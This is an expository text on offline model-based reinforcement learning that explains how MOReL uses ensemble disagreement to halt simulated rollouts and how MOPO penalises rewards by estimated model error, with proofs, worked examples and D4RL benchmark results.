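# Model disagreement as a halting signal in offline model-based reinforcement learning

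## Why does a policy trained inside a learned model need a warning signal?

Offline model-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from records alone. An algorithm first fits a simulator to a fixed dataset of past behaviour, then trains the program by trial and error inside that simulator. The approach suits fields where trial and error on the real system is expensive or dangerous, and Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives health care, industrial control and autonomous driving as examples. However, the simulator is wrong in some situations, and trial and error tends to lead the program into them.

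Two methods set the pattern for dealing with this problem. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends a simulated episode early when several simulators trained on the same data make different predictions. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) lets the episode continue but reduces the reward in proportion to the simulator's estimated error. Both depend on a warning signal that the algorithm can compute without access to the real system.

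### States, actions and values

Researchers usually formalize the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot often used in this literature, the state lists joint angles and speeds, an action sets the motor torques, and the reward is mostly for moving forward.

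A policy, written π, gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy acts from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

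Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Most algorithms learn Q from this relation. Given a transition from s to s′, they compute a target, r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in s′, and move Q(s, a) a little towards it. This is called bootstrapping, because the target is itself partly an estimate. It lets the algorithm learn before an episode finishes, but an error in the value of s′ passes back to s, and from s to the states before it.

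### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives only a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′) collected by a behaviour policy, which may be a mixture of policies. Jeen points out that copying the behaviour policy is enough if it was already optimal. If the data is mediocre, the algorithm has to piece together behaviour that is better than any single recorded episode.

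A better policy acts differently from the behaviour policy and reaches different states, so its distribution of states and actions differs from the one in the data. This difference is called distribution shift. An online learner also faces it but can try a doubtful action and observe the result, whereas an offline learner has to rely on its own prediction.

Most of the experiments in this field use one benchmark, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built for the offline setting. Its best-known part covers three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with four main kinds of dataset for each:

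| Dataset | Origin of the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training up to the medium level | about 101,000 to 201,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data | 2 million |

Some papers call the medium-replay data "mixed", a name that Fu and colleagues give to an unrelated dataset of a robot arm in a kitchen. A medium dataset is large but narrow because one policy produced all of it, while medium-replay is much smaller but contains data from many policies, ranging from very poor to decent.

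A D4RL score rescales the raw return:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that chooses actions uniformly at random scores 0. For the three robots, a score of 100 corresponds to the return of an expert policy trained with the online algorithm soft actor-critic. A policy that beats this expert scores above 100.

### The training loop

Most of the model-based methods here descend from model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) designed for online use in *When to Trust Your Model*. With a fixed dataset, MBPO runs as follows.

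1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the data. Each is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance, over the next state and the reward. The members differ in their random starting weights and in the resampled portion of the data they see.
2. Draw a starting state from the dataset. Let the current policy choose an action, pick one ensemble member at random, and sample the next state from its prediction. Repeat for k steps. The result is a rollout, a short stretch of synthetic experience.
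3. Store the rollouts and update the Q-function and the policy on a mixture of stored and real transitions.
4. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

The number k is small because prediction errors compound. A slightly wrong prediction at step one means that the model predicts step two from a slightly wrong state, which adds to the error. On Hopper, Janner and colleagues got their best results by lengthening rollouts from 1 step to 15 over the course of training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Their model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but these trained worse policies than short ones did. At 500 steps the predictions were too poor for effective learning.

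An episode of Hopper lasts up to 1,000 steps, however, so a policy trained on 15-step rollouts must still account for rewards hundreds of steps away. Bootstrapping makes this possible by using the Q-function's estimate for a rollout's last state in place of all the reward that would have followed. Training on short rollouts therefore relies less on the dynamics model and more on the Q-function, which creates new problems at states that rollouts reach only on their last step.

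### Optimisation selects errors

Model exploitation occurs when a policy earns high reward in the learned model because of the model's errors, but fails to earn it in the real environment. Random errors are enough to cause this, even in an unbiased model, if training selects for the highest predicted reward.

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions, each with a true value of 0. Its estimate of each action's value has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and the expected maximum of 100 such draws is about 2.5. The agent therefore overestimates the value of its chosen action by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 actions, the average overestimate grows to about 3.2, so a more thorough search makes the error larger.

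The errors differ in size when the data cover some actions better than others. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 90 of the actions and 1 for the other 10, the highest estimate is about 0.25 among the 90 well-covered actions and about 1.5 among the 10 poorly covered ones. The action with the highest estimate overall is one of those 10 more than 99% of the time, although they are no better than the rest. Policy training repeats this selection at every update, over continuous actions and whole sequences of them, and bootstrapping carries the inflated values back to earlier states.

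Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had put the problem in the form of a theorem. They analysed the plainest possible procedure, which they call Batch: sample transitions from some data distribution ν, fit the best available model, plan in it, and deploy the resulting policy π̂. Their setting has costs to minimise in place of rewards. For any comparison policy π′, the expected discounted cost J satisfies

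J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) · H · ε_model

Here ε_plan measures how far the planner fell short of π′ inside the model, and ε_model is the model's average error on the data distribution. H equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of possible costs, so it is 9,900 when γ = 0.99 and costs lie between 0 and 1. The coefficient c(π) is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often policy π visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data.

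Nobody can do much about c(π′), since a dataset cannot help an algorithm compete with a policy that spends its time where there are no data. The damage comes from c(π̂), because the planner picks π̂ after seeing the model. If the model underestimates the cost of a rarely visited region, the planner tends to choose policies that visit it. When the data come from an existing policy, c(π̂) can be arbitrarily large and π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than that policy. Ross and Bagnell also show that the bound is tight by constructing cases where it holds with equality. Their remedy, which offline learning rules out, was to run the learned policy in the real system, add what it encounters to the data, and refit the model.

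The theorem describes a worst case, and the evidence on typical cases is more mixed than the theorem suggests. Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, then kept optimising the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, though more slowly when the model had more data. Yet a finished Hopper policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment, and across their environments the model tended to underestimate real returns. They attribute this to the short rollouts. But their loop also kept collecting real data, so a policy that entered a badly modelled region would soon have produced the transitions needed to correct the model. In *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, He (2023) stresses that the offline version cannot correct the model this way.

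Yu and colleagues ran unmodified MBPO on two offline tasks, where it clearly beat soft actor-critic, which uses no model. This is a low bar because neither method was designed for offline use. The result still suggests that a model used without safeguards is often useful but sometimes badly wrong, and the practical question is how to tell which case applies at a given state and action.

### What disagreement measures

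Ideally, the agent would use the model's true error at each state-action pair, but computing it requires the real environment. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can serve as a substitute. In the example of the 100 actions, suppose each action has a second estimate with a fresh, independent error. The winning action's first estimate is about 2.5, but its second averages 0. The gap between them reveals the lucky error without the agent needing to know the true value.

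Something similar should hold for dynamics models. Where transitions are plentiful, training fits every member of the ensemble to the same recorded outcomes, so their predictions are close together. Far from the data, the training objective hardly constrains the networks. Their predictions there depend on their random starting weights and on which samples each was trained on, so they are likely to differ. In the following chapters, disagreement means how far apart the members' mean predictions are for a given state and action. Kidambi and colleagues call this discrepancy.

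This argument gives a reason to expect a correlation but doesn't guarantee one. The ensemble members share an architecture and most of their data, so their errors are not independent in the way the example assumed, and the members can all agree on a wrong prediction.

Disagreement is also meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data is added, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. If a robot's foot slips on a wet patch half the time, more data will establish those odds but won't make the next step predictable. A model that has learned the odds is not in error, so there is no reason to warn the policy away. As Janner and colleagues describe their ensemble, the variance that each network outputs captures the aleatoric part, while the differences between networks, which arise from resampling the data, account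 for the epistemic part. Two networks therefore disagree if they predict narrow spreads of outcomes around different points, but not if they predict the same wide spread.

D4RL is a weak test of whether a method can distinguish the model's uncertainty from randomness in the environment. Fu and colleagues list such randomness among the properties their benchmark does not explore in depth, and they name financial markets and health care as areas where it matters.

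E³ and R-MAX, two early algorithms for exploring an unfamiliar environment, already divided the state space into known and unknown regions, though Kidambi and colleagues note that the purpose was not to encourage pessimism. In a small environment, an algorithm can make this division by counting its visits to each state. Counting doesn't help in Hopper, where states are continuous and practically never recur, and no one had produced a workable version of E³ with neural networks. MOReL kept the strict division into known and unknown regions but based it on disagreement between models instead of visit counts, and used it to keep the policy out of the unknown region.

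## How does MOReL turn disagreement into a halt state?

MOReL separates known from unknown regions within the simulator and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so any standard planning method can train the policy. Kidambi and colleagues prove results for an ideal version of the method, which needs a quantity that nobody can compute without the real environment. Their practical version replaces that quantity with the disagreement between four neural networks.

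### The ideal detector and the pessimistic MDP

The ideal version compares the learned transition rule P̂(s′ | s, a) with the true rule P(s′ | s, a) by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a robot's foot slips 51% of the time in some situation and the model predicts 50%, the distance is 0.01.

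Given a tolerance α, the unknown state-action detector labels a pair (s, a) as known if the distance between P̂ and P is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. A pair can therefore be labelled unknown even though the model is accurate there, if the data cannot establish that accuracy. The policy then loses an opportunity but is not exposed to a model error. According to Kidambi and colleagues, the known region grows with more data close to the pair and with a representation that generalises well, such as one based on physics.

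The pessimistic MDP is the learned model with one extra state, HALT, and two changed rules:

- **Transitions.** After a known pair, the next state comes from P̂ as usual. After an unknown pair, the next state is HALT with certainty, and every action in HALT leads back to HALT.
- **Rewards.** HALT pays −κ at every step. All other states pay their ordinary reward r(s, a), which the method assumes is known.

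MOReL fits the dynamics model, builds the detector and the pessimistic MDP, and then runs a planner in that MDP. Before planning, it can optionally train a starting policy to imitate the dataset (behaviour cloning). This policy begins its simulated episodes mostly in known regions, where it can collect rewards before its first halt.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment (a return here, not a cost as in Ross and Bagnell's theorem) and J_pess(π) its expected return in the pessimistic MDP. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and the halt penalty κ equals R_max. Kidambi and colleagues prove that every policy satisfies

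J_pess(π) ≤ J(π) + ε_start + ε_model

J_pess(π) ≥ J(π) − ε_start − ε_model − (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γ^T]

The term ε_start is 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the true and the estimated distribution of starting states, and it is usually small. The model-error term is

ε_model = 2γ · R_max · α / (1 − γ)²

The hitting time T is the first step at which π takes an unknown action in the real environment, or infinity if π never takes one.

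The first inequality limits model exploitation. However hard the planner searches, a policy's return in the pessimistic MDP can exceed its real return by at most the two error terms. The second inequality limits how much the method undervalues a policy, and only this one includes the hitting time.

The proof uses a third MDP, which has the same halts as the pessimistic MDP but follows the true transition rule at known pairs. The first step is to compare this MDP with the pessimistic one by coupling, which means running the same policy in both with shared random numbers so that the two runs stay in the same state as long as possible. At a known pair the two transition rules differ by at most α, so the runs can be made to reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. After t steps, the probability that they have not separated is at least (1 − α)^t. Once they separate, their rewards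 differ by at most 2R_max per step. The total difference is therefore at most the sum over t of γ^t · (1 − (1 − α)^t) · 2R_max, and since 1 − (1 − α)^t is at most αt, this sum is at most ε_model.

The second step compares the third MDP with the real environment. The two follow the same rules until the policy takes an unknown action at time T. After that, the halted run receives −R_max at every step, for a total of −R_max/(1 − γ), the lowest return possible with these rewards. The real run's return from that point lies between this minimum and +R_max/(1 − γ). Halting therefore never raises a policy's return, and it lowers the return by at most γ^T · 2R_max/(1 − γ), where γ^T discounts the loss because it begins at step T.

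With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the hitting-time term is about 181 for a policy that leaves the known region at step 10. It falls to about 73 if the policy leaves at step 100, 1.3 at step 500, and 0 if it never leaves.

The model-error term is much harder to keep small. With the same γ and R_max, and with α = 0.01, it equals 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198. All possible returns lie between −100 and 100, a range of 200, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing even though the model is within one percentage point of the truth at every known pair. The last simplification in the proof inflates the term, but the sum before that step is still 99.5, about half the range. With a 1% chance of error per step, the two runs separate after about 100 steps on average, and with γ = 0.99 rewards 100 steps away still matter. The bound is informative only when α is far below 1 − γ. At α = 0.0005 the term falls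 to 9.9. Because estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0005 takes about 400 times as much data at each pair.

The theorem still improves on what Ross and Bagnell could prove for unguarded planning. Their bound depends on c(π̂), the learned policy's departure from the data, whereas in MOReL's bound the learned policy's own visits to unknown regions have dropped out. Suppose the planner gets within ε_plan of the best policy in the pessimistic MDP. Then for any comparison policy π′,

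J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − ε_plan − 2ε_start − 2ε_model − (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γ^T′]

where T′ is the hitting time of π′. The argument takes three steps: the real return of π̂ is not much below its pessimistic return, its pessimistic return is nearly as high as that of π′, and the pessimistic return of π′ is below its real return by no more than the second inequality allows. A dataset that misses part of what a good policy does will still hurt. If π′ is the behaviour policy itself, enough data make every pair that it visits known, the hitting time becomes infinite, and MOReL does at least about as well as the policy that collected the data.

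In the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid the loss from missing data. Kidambi and colleagues prove this with a chain of states in which only the last state gives a reward and only one of three actions moves forward at each state. The dataset contains the first step of the chain, a step back, and the last state, but nothing in between. An algorithm starting at the beginning has to guess the right action at every state in the middle, so its expected time to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The loss in this example is within a logarithmic factor of MOReL's upper bound for large datasets.

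### The practical detector

For their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues train an ensemble of four networks, which differ in their starting weights and in the order of their training batches. Each network f_i predicts the mean of the next state, and the disagreement at a pair is the largest distance between any two of these predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

To set a threshold, they compute the disagreement at every pair in the dataset and take its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

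threshold = μ + β · σ

During planning, a rollout ends at the first state-action pair whose disagreement exceeds the threshold. A smaller constant β lowers the threshold and makes planning more cautious. At β = 0, rollouts halt wherever disagreement is above average, which includes many pairs from the dataset itself. The largest allowed β sets the threshold at the highest disagreement in the dataset, so no recorded pair triggers a halt. MOReL searches for β between these two values in steps of 5.

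For example, if the state is a single number and the four networks predict 0.98, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.40, the largest gap is 1.40 − 0.98 = 0.42. If disagreement over the dataset has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.04, then β = 5 gives a threshold of 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.30, so the rollout halts. Without the fourth network, the largest gap would be 0.07 and the rollout would continue. Because the rule uses the maximum gap, one outlying prediction is enough to cause a halt, and adding networks cannot lower the disagreement at a given state-action pair.

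MOReL needs a strict test because its rollouts are long. MBPO did best on Hopper with rollouts of at most 15 steps, whereas MOReL's run for up to 400. Over a long rollout, the policy is more likely to reach a region where the model is wrong, but the detector is also more likely to raise a false alarm. If each ordinary step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, fewer than 2% of rollouts reach step 400.

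The theorem doesn't cover this practical detector because it assumes that the model's error is at most α at every known pair, and low disagreement doesn't guarantee this. If the true next state in the example is 2.00 and the networks predict 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05, the disagreement is only 0.07, so the rollout continues on a prediction that is wrong by about 1. The threshold also depends on how much the ensemble disagrees on the dataset. A poorly trained ensemble that disagrees everywhere, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.12, would have a threshold of 0.90, so the first example's gap of 0.42 wouldn't trigger a halt.

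The two quantities also differ in kind. Hopper's simulator is deterministic, so the true next state is a single point, and a Gaussian prediction has a total variation distance of 1 from a single point no matter how narrow and well placed it is. Applied literally with MOReL's Gaussian models, the ideal detector would label every state-action pair in Hopper unknown. The distance between mean predictions suits such a task better, but no value of β corresponds to a value of α. How closely disagreement follows real error therefore has to be measured, and a later chapter takes up that question.

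A version of the guarantee holds for disagreement if the ensemble includes every model in the model class that fits the data almost as well as the best one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about wrong reward labels, analyses a variant of MOReL that uses this set of models and learns the reward as well as the transitions. A pair is known if no two models in the set differ there by more than a small amount ξ. With a suitable cut-off for "almost as well", the set contains the true environment with high probability. When it does, every model in the set is within ξ of the truth at every known pair, so agreement implies accuracy.

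Four trained networks are at best four members of that set. Their largest disagreement can't exceed the largest in the whole set and may be far smaller, so the practical detector may label pairs as known that the analysed one would reject. The analysis also loses something that Kidambi and colleagues had counted as a strength of MOReL, which is that the networks generalise and so let the policy use state-action pairs missing from the data. In the proof, such pairs are always unknown, because one can change a model's reward there without affecting its fit to the data. In the guarantee that Li and colleagues obtain, the gap to a comparison policy that the data cover shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of transitions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

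### Choosing the halt reward

A halt state discourages exploration of unknown regions only if halting is worse than continuing. Suppose that every known step has a reward of −1, that HALT has a reward of 0, and that γ = 0.9. A policy that stays in the known region forever has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. A policy that takes an unknown action on its first step receives −1 for that step and 0 afterwards, so its return is −1. Training would favor the second policy, which leads to the states where the model is least reliable.

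This outcome doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires κ to equal R_max, which is 1 here. With κ = 1, HALT gives a reward of −1 per step, both policies have a return of −10, and halting no longer has an advantage. In general, the return from HALT should be no higher than the worst return from continuing.

The practical version of MOReL departs from the definition here too. It ends the rollout and assigns a large negative reward, the lowest reward in the dataset minus an offset chosen from 30, 50, 100 and 200. If the policy receives this reward only once, the offset has to make up for all the steps that the rollout skips. In the same task with γ = 0.99, staying in the known region gives a total return of about −100. With an offset of 50, the setting for Hopper, halting immediately gives −51, so the policy would again get a higher return by halting.

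Kidambi and colleagues nevertheless found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered in their experiments, as long as the halt reward was zero or negative. Their tasks mostly reward forward speed, so a step in the known region usually gives a positive reward, and halting ends those rewards. If each further step gives a reward of 3 and γ = 0.99, an early halt forfeits up to 300 even when the penalty is zero. They leave open how much the penalty matters in other tasks. Tasks that give a negative reward for each step until the agent reaches a goal are common, and Li and colleagues themselves rescale the rewards of Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, to lie between −1 and 0. A halt reward of zero would be a mistake in such a task, because the agent could avoid further negative rewards by halting.

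### What pessimism teaches when the rewards are wrong

Suppose someone replaces every reward in the dataset with zero and runs MOReL with a negative halt reward. Known steps then give zero reward, so policies' returns differ only because of whether and when they halt, and any policy that never halts is optimal. The policy therefore learns to stay where the networks agree. Whether this behaviour is useful depends on the dataset's contents.

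Li and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with five offline algorithms, none of them model-based. They trained each on the true rewards and on three wrong versions: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with the sign reversed. The table gives D4RL scores on two Hopper datasets for one of the algorithms, ATAC, which uses explicitly pessimistic value estimates.

| Policy | Medium dataset | Medium-replay dataset |
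|---|---|---|
| behaviour policy | 44.3 | 15.0 |
| behaviour cloning | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 84.8 | 101.5 |
| ATAC, zero rewards | 94.0 | 65.7 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 91.5 | 48.1 |

On the medium dataset, all three wrong versions produced better policies than the true rewards. Those policies kept the robot upright for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with 808 steps for the policy trained on true rewards and an average of 457 steps in the data.

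To explain these results, Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, maximising the labelled reward while staying within the data over the long term. They call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The proof relies on such an algorithm performing well under every reward function that matches the labels on the data, including one that heavily penalises leaving the data.

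A small grid world shows how the constraint can replace the reward. An agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Of 500 recorded episodes, 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 walk into the lava, where the recording stops. Behaviour cloning imitates the majority, so it walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI assigns the lowest possible value to anything the data don't cover. It reaches the key with the best possible return of 0.92 under all four versions of the rewards, because only the successful episodes continue to the end and so only the route to the key stays within the data throughout.

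Hopper's medium dataset has a similar bias. An episode ends when the robot falls, and its score is almost proportional to its length, so an algorithm that only tries to stay within the data learns to hop. The more varied medium-replay dataset contains more ways to stay upright, so the true rewards matter much more there. A more diverse dataset can therefore make a pessimistic algorithm more sensitive to errors in the rewards. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, and on most HalfCheetah datasets the wrong rewards gave results no better than imitation.

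Two features of the design make the Hopper results look somewhat stronger than they are. First, Li and colleagues tuned one or two settings for each dataset and each version of the rewards, and chose them by the true score, which let in some information about the true reward. Second, before training on wrong rewards, they removed the transitions in which the robot falls, because otherwise a fall would count as a way to stay within the data. With the same transitions removed, ATAC trained on the true rewards scored 88.1 on the medium dataset, which narrows the gap between true and wrong rewards but doesn't close it.

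Li and colleagues prove that their variant of MOReL has the survival instinct if the halt penalty is large enough, but they did not run it, and they leave tests of model-based methods to others. If the result carries over to MOReL in practice, a high score on Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems that a method maximises reward well, since much of the score may come from the robot learning not to fall because of the halt state.

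### The experiments of 2020

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on the three D4RL robots and the four-legged Ant. For each robot they collected five datasets, each with the equivalent of 1 million steps. One dataset came from a partly trained policy alone, and the other four mixed this policy with noisier versions of it and with random actions. This made 20 settings, separate from D4RL's. They compared MOReL with BCQ, BEAR and several variants of BRAC, which use no dynamics model and keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

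MOReL had the highest average return in 12 of the 20 settings: all five Ant datasets, all five Hopper datasets and two of the Walker2d datasets. The next best method, a variant of BRAC, led in 5. On HalfCheetah, another method beat MOReL on every dataset. D4RL showed a similar pattern, with MOReL scoring best on 5 of 12 datasets in the paper's own comparison, all of them for Hopper or Walker2d. HalfCheetah is the robot whose episodes never end early, so these results are roughly what one would expect if part of MOReL's advantage came from learning not to fall. But the experiments were not designed to test that idea, and HalfCheetah differs from the other robots in other ways.

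These results date from 2020, and the comparison was not perfectly even. Kidambi and colleagues averaged MOReL's results over five random seeds with the same settings for each, but took the competitors' results from an earlier paper that had tuned each seed separately, which favours the competitors. On the other hand, MOReL used a known reward function and added the robot's centre-of-mass velocity to the state so that it could compute the reward.

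Lower-quality data led to worse performance, as the hitting-time term suggests. When the dataset came from an untrained random policy instead of the partly trained one, MOReL's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant.

A more direct test of the halt state compares MOReL with planning in the learned model without any safeguard. Kidambi and colleagues ran both methods on the data from the partly trained policy and tracked their real returns during training. Planning without a safeguard performed well at first, similarly to BCQ and BEAR. After a few hundred policy updates, its real return dropped on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which is consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the model. MOReL's real return rose almost steadily and stayed high. Its return in the pessimistic MDP never went far above its real return, as the first inequality of the theorem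 would require if the theorem applied.

The most informative experiment varied the threshold on Hopper. The thresholds were multiples of the largest disagreement in the dataset. The halt reward was zero, so halting lowered the return only because the policy missed the rewards it would have collected afterward. Each return is an average over the last 100 of 1,000 policy updates.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the dataset's largest disagreement | Return in the pessimistic MDP | Real return |
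|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| no halts | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The real return is highest at an intermediate threshold equal to the largest disagreement in the dataset, where the detector halts a rollout only if the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded pair. With strict thresholds, the model underestimates the policy's return by more than 700, because rollouts end early that would have continued in reality. These policies also perform worse in the real environment. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt endings, which make the return change in jumps and therefore harder to optimise. With no halts, the model predicts a return of 3,656, but the policy earns 2,810.

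The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight, because it covers only one robot and gives no error bars. Raising the threshold only removes halts, so with positive rewards it can't lower the best achievable return in the pessimistic MDP. Yet the reported return in that MDP falls from 3,543 to 3,246 between thresholds of 1.0 and 5.0. That drop must come from imperfect optimisation or chance variation between runs, and it is larger than the difference of 236 in real return between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0. The gap between predicted and real return without halts is much larger, at 846.

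A more serious difficulty for anyone using the method on a real problem is that Kidambi and colleagues set their hyperparameters by running policies in the real environment, as earlier papers had done. They kept most settings fixed across the five datasets for each robot but tuned β, and with it the halting threshold, for each dataset. They recommend more caution when the return in the pessimistic MDP is well above the real return, but that comparison also requires the real environment. A user with just the dataset would see only the middle column of the table, where planning with no halts has the highest number.

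## How does MOPO's reward penalty differ from a hard stop?

MOPO reduces the reward where the model is unreliable but does not end the rollout there, so a policy can learn to cross an unfamiliar region if the predicted rewards beyond it are high enough. MOReL's halt state prevents this. Yu and colleagues wanted to allow such crossings because a dataset may lack the states that a good policy would visit, and because the user may want a policy for a different task from the one the behaviour policy was performing.

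A penalty of this kind requires a way to convert prediction error into units of reward. Yu and colleagues derive the conversion from how much return a policy can lose when the model's predictions are wrong by a given amount.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong return

Let J_model(π) be the expected return of policy π in the learned model and J(π) its real return. The model and the environment share the same rewards and starting states and differ only in their transition rules, P̂ and P. For a state-action pair, the value gap is

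G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] with s′ drawn from P̂ − E[V(s′)] with s′ drawn from P

where V is the policy's value function in the real environment. If the model predicts a next state worth 50 and the true next state is worth 40, the gap is 10. If the two states are different but equally valuable, the gap is 0.

The telescoping lemma, which Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work, turns these one-step gaps into an exact formula for the error in the return:

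J_model(π) − J(π) = γ · E_model[ G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E_model is an average over rollouts of π in the learned model. For the proof, let W_j be the expected return when the model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates all later ones. W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the model return as j grows, so the total error is the sum of the differences W_{j+1} − W_j. The runs that define W_j and W_{j+1} are identical up to the action at step j. The next state then comes from the environment for W_j and from the model for W_{j+1}. After that, both runs continue in the real environment, where V is the expected return from a state. Therefore W_{j+1} − W_j is γ^{j+1} times the average of G(s_j, a_j), and summing over j gives the lemma.

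MOReL's proof assumes the worst possible outcome after an error, whereas the telescoping lemma counts an error only to the extent that it changes the value of the next state.

Rearranging the lemma gives

J(π) = E_model[ sum over t of γ^t · (r(s_t, a_t) − γG(s_t, a_t)) ]

If an algorithm could subtract γG from every reward, a policy's return in the model would equal its real return, so the policy could not gain from the model's errors. The algorithm can use the model to generate the states in this formula without limit, but it cannot compute G, which depends on the true transition rule and the true value function.

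### Replacing the gap with a bound

Yu and colleagues replace G with an upper bound that no longer contains the value function. They choose a set F of functions on states and measure how far apart the two transition rules can appear to any function in the set:

d_F(P̂, P) = max over f in F of | E[f(s′)] with s′ from P̂ − E[f(s′)] with s′ from P |

The quantity d_F is an integral probability metric. If the value function is c times some member of F, then |G(s, a)| is at most c · d_F. Which F to use depends on what one assumes about the value function.

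The weaker assumption is that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Values then lie between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), and the relevant distance is the total variation distance that MOReL also uses:

|G(s, a)| ≤ (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · TV(P̂, P)

Yu and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from this bound, but their definition of total variation requires it when rewards can be negative. The omission changes the constant in the theory and does not affect the practical method.

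The stronger assumption is that V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, so nearby states have similar values. The bound is then L times the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic model, this is just the distance between the predicted and true next states. As with MOReL, such a distance suits a simulated robot better than total variation does. Yu and colleagues still prefer the first option in general, because users can rarely verify the stronger assumption.

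### The penalised reward and its guarantee

An admissible error estimator is a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than the true distance d_F at any state-action pair. Given one, MOPO trains the policy in the learned model with the reward

r_pen(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a), where λ = γc

Because λu is at least γ|G| everywhere, every policy's return with this reward, J_pen(π), is at most its real return J(π). MOReL's corresponding inequality needs an error term, because small model errors at state-action pairs that count as known can raise the pessimistic return above the real one. MOPO penalises these small errors too, so its inequality holds without an error term.

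For the main theorem, let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along rollouts of π in the model. If π̂ has the highest penalised return, then for every policy π

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · U(π)

The proof is a chain of four steps:

1. J(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π̂), because penalised returns never exceed real ones.
2. J_pen(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π), because π̂ is the best policy under the penalised reward.
3. J_pen(π) = J_model(π) − λU(π), by the definition of the penalty.
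4. J_model(π) ≥ J(π) − λU(π), because the telescoping lemma limits the model's error in both directions.

The bound subtracts λU(π) from the comparison policy's return twice, once because the penalty lowers its score and once because the model may already have undervalued it. If π is the behaviour policy, U(π) should be small because the model learned from that policy's data, so MOPO should do about as well as the behaviour policy. If π is the optimal policy, the possible shortfall depends on how uncertain the model is along the optimal route. Yu and colleagues also state the result in terms of a risk budget δ, with the learned policy at most 2λδ worse than the best policy whose U(π) is no greater than δ. A larger budget admits better policies for comparison but loosens the bound. The inequality holds for every δ, so there is no need to choose one.

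Admissibility alone doesn't protect against model errors. The estimator also has to be large where the model is wrong and small in the regions that good policies visit. For example, the constant estimator u = 1 is admissible because total variation never exceeds 1. But in a task without early endings, it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and training would produce the same policy as planning with no penalty. The guarantee would still be true, but 2λU(π) would be so large that the guarantee excludes nothing.

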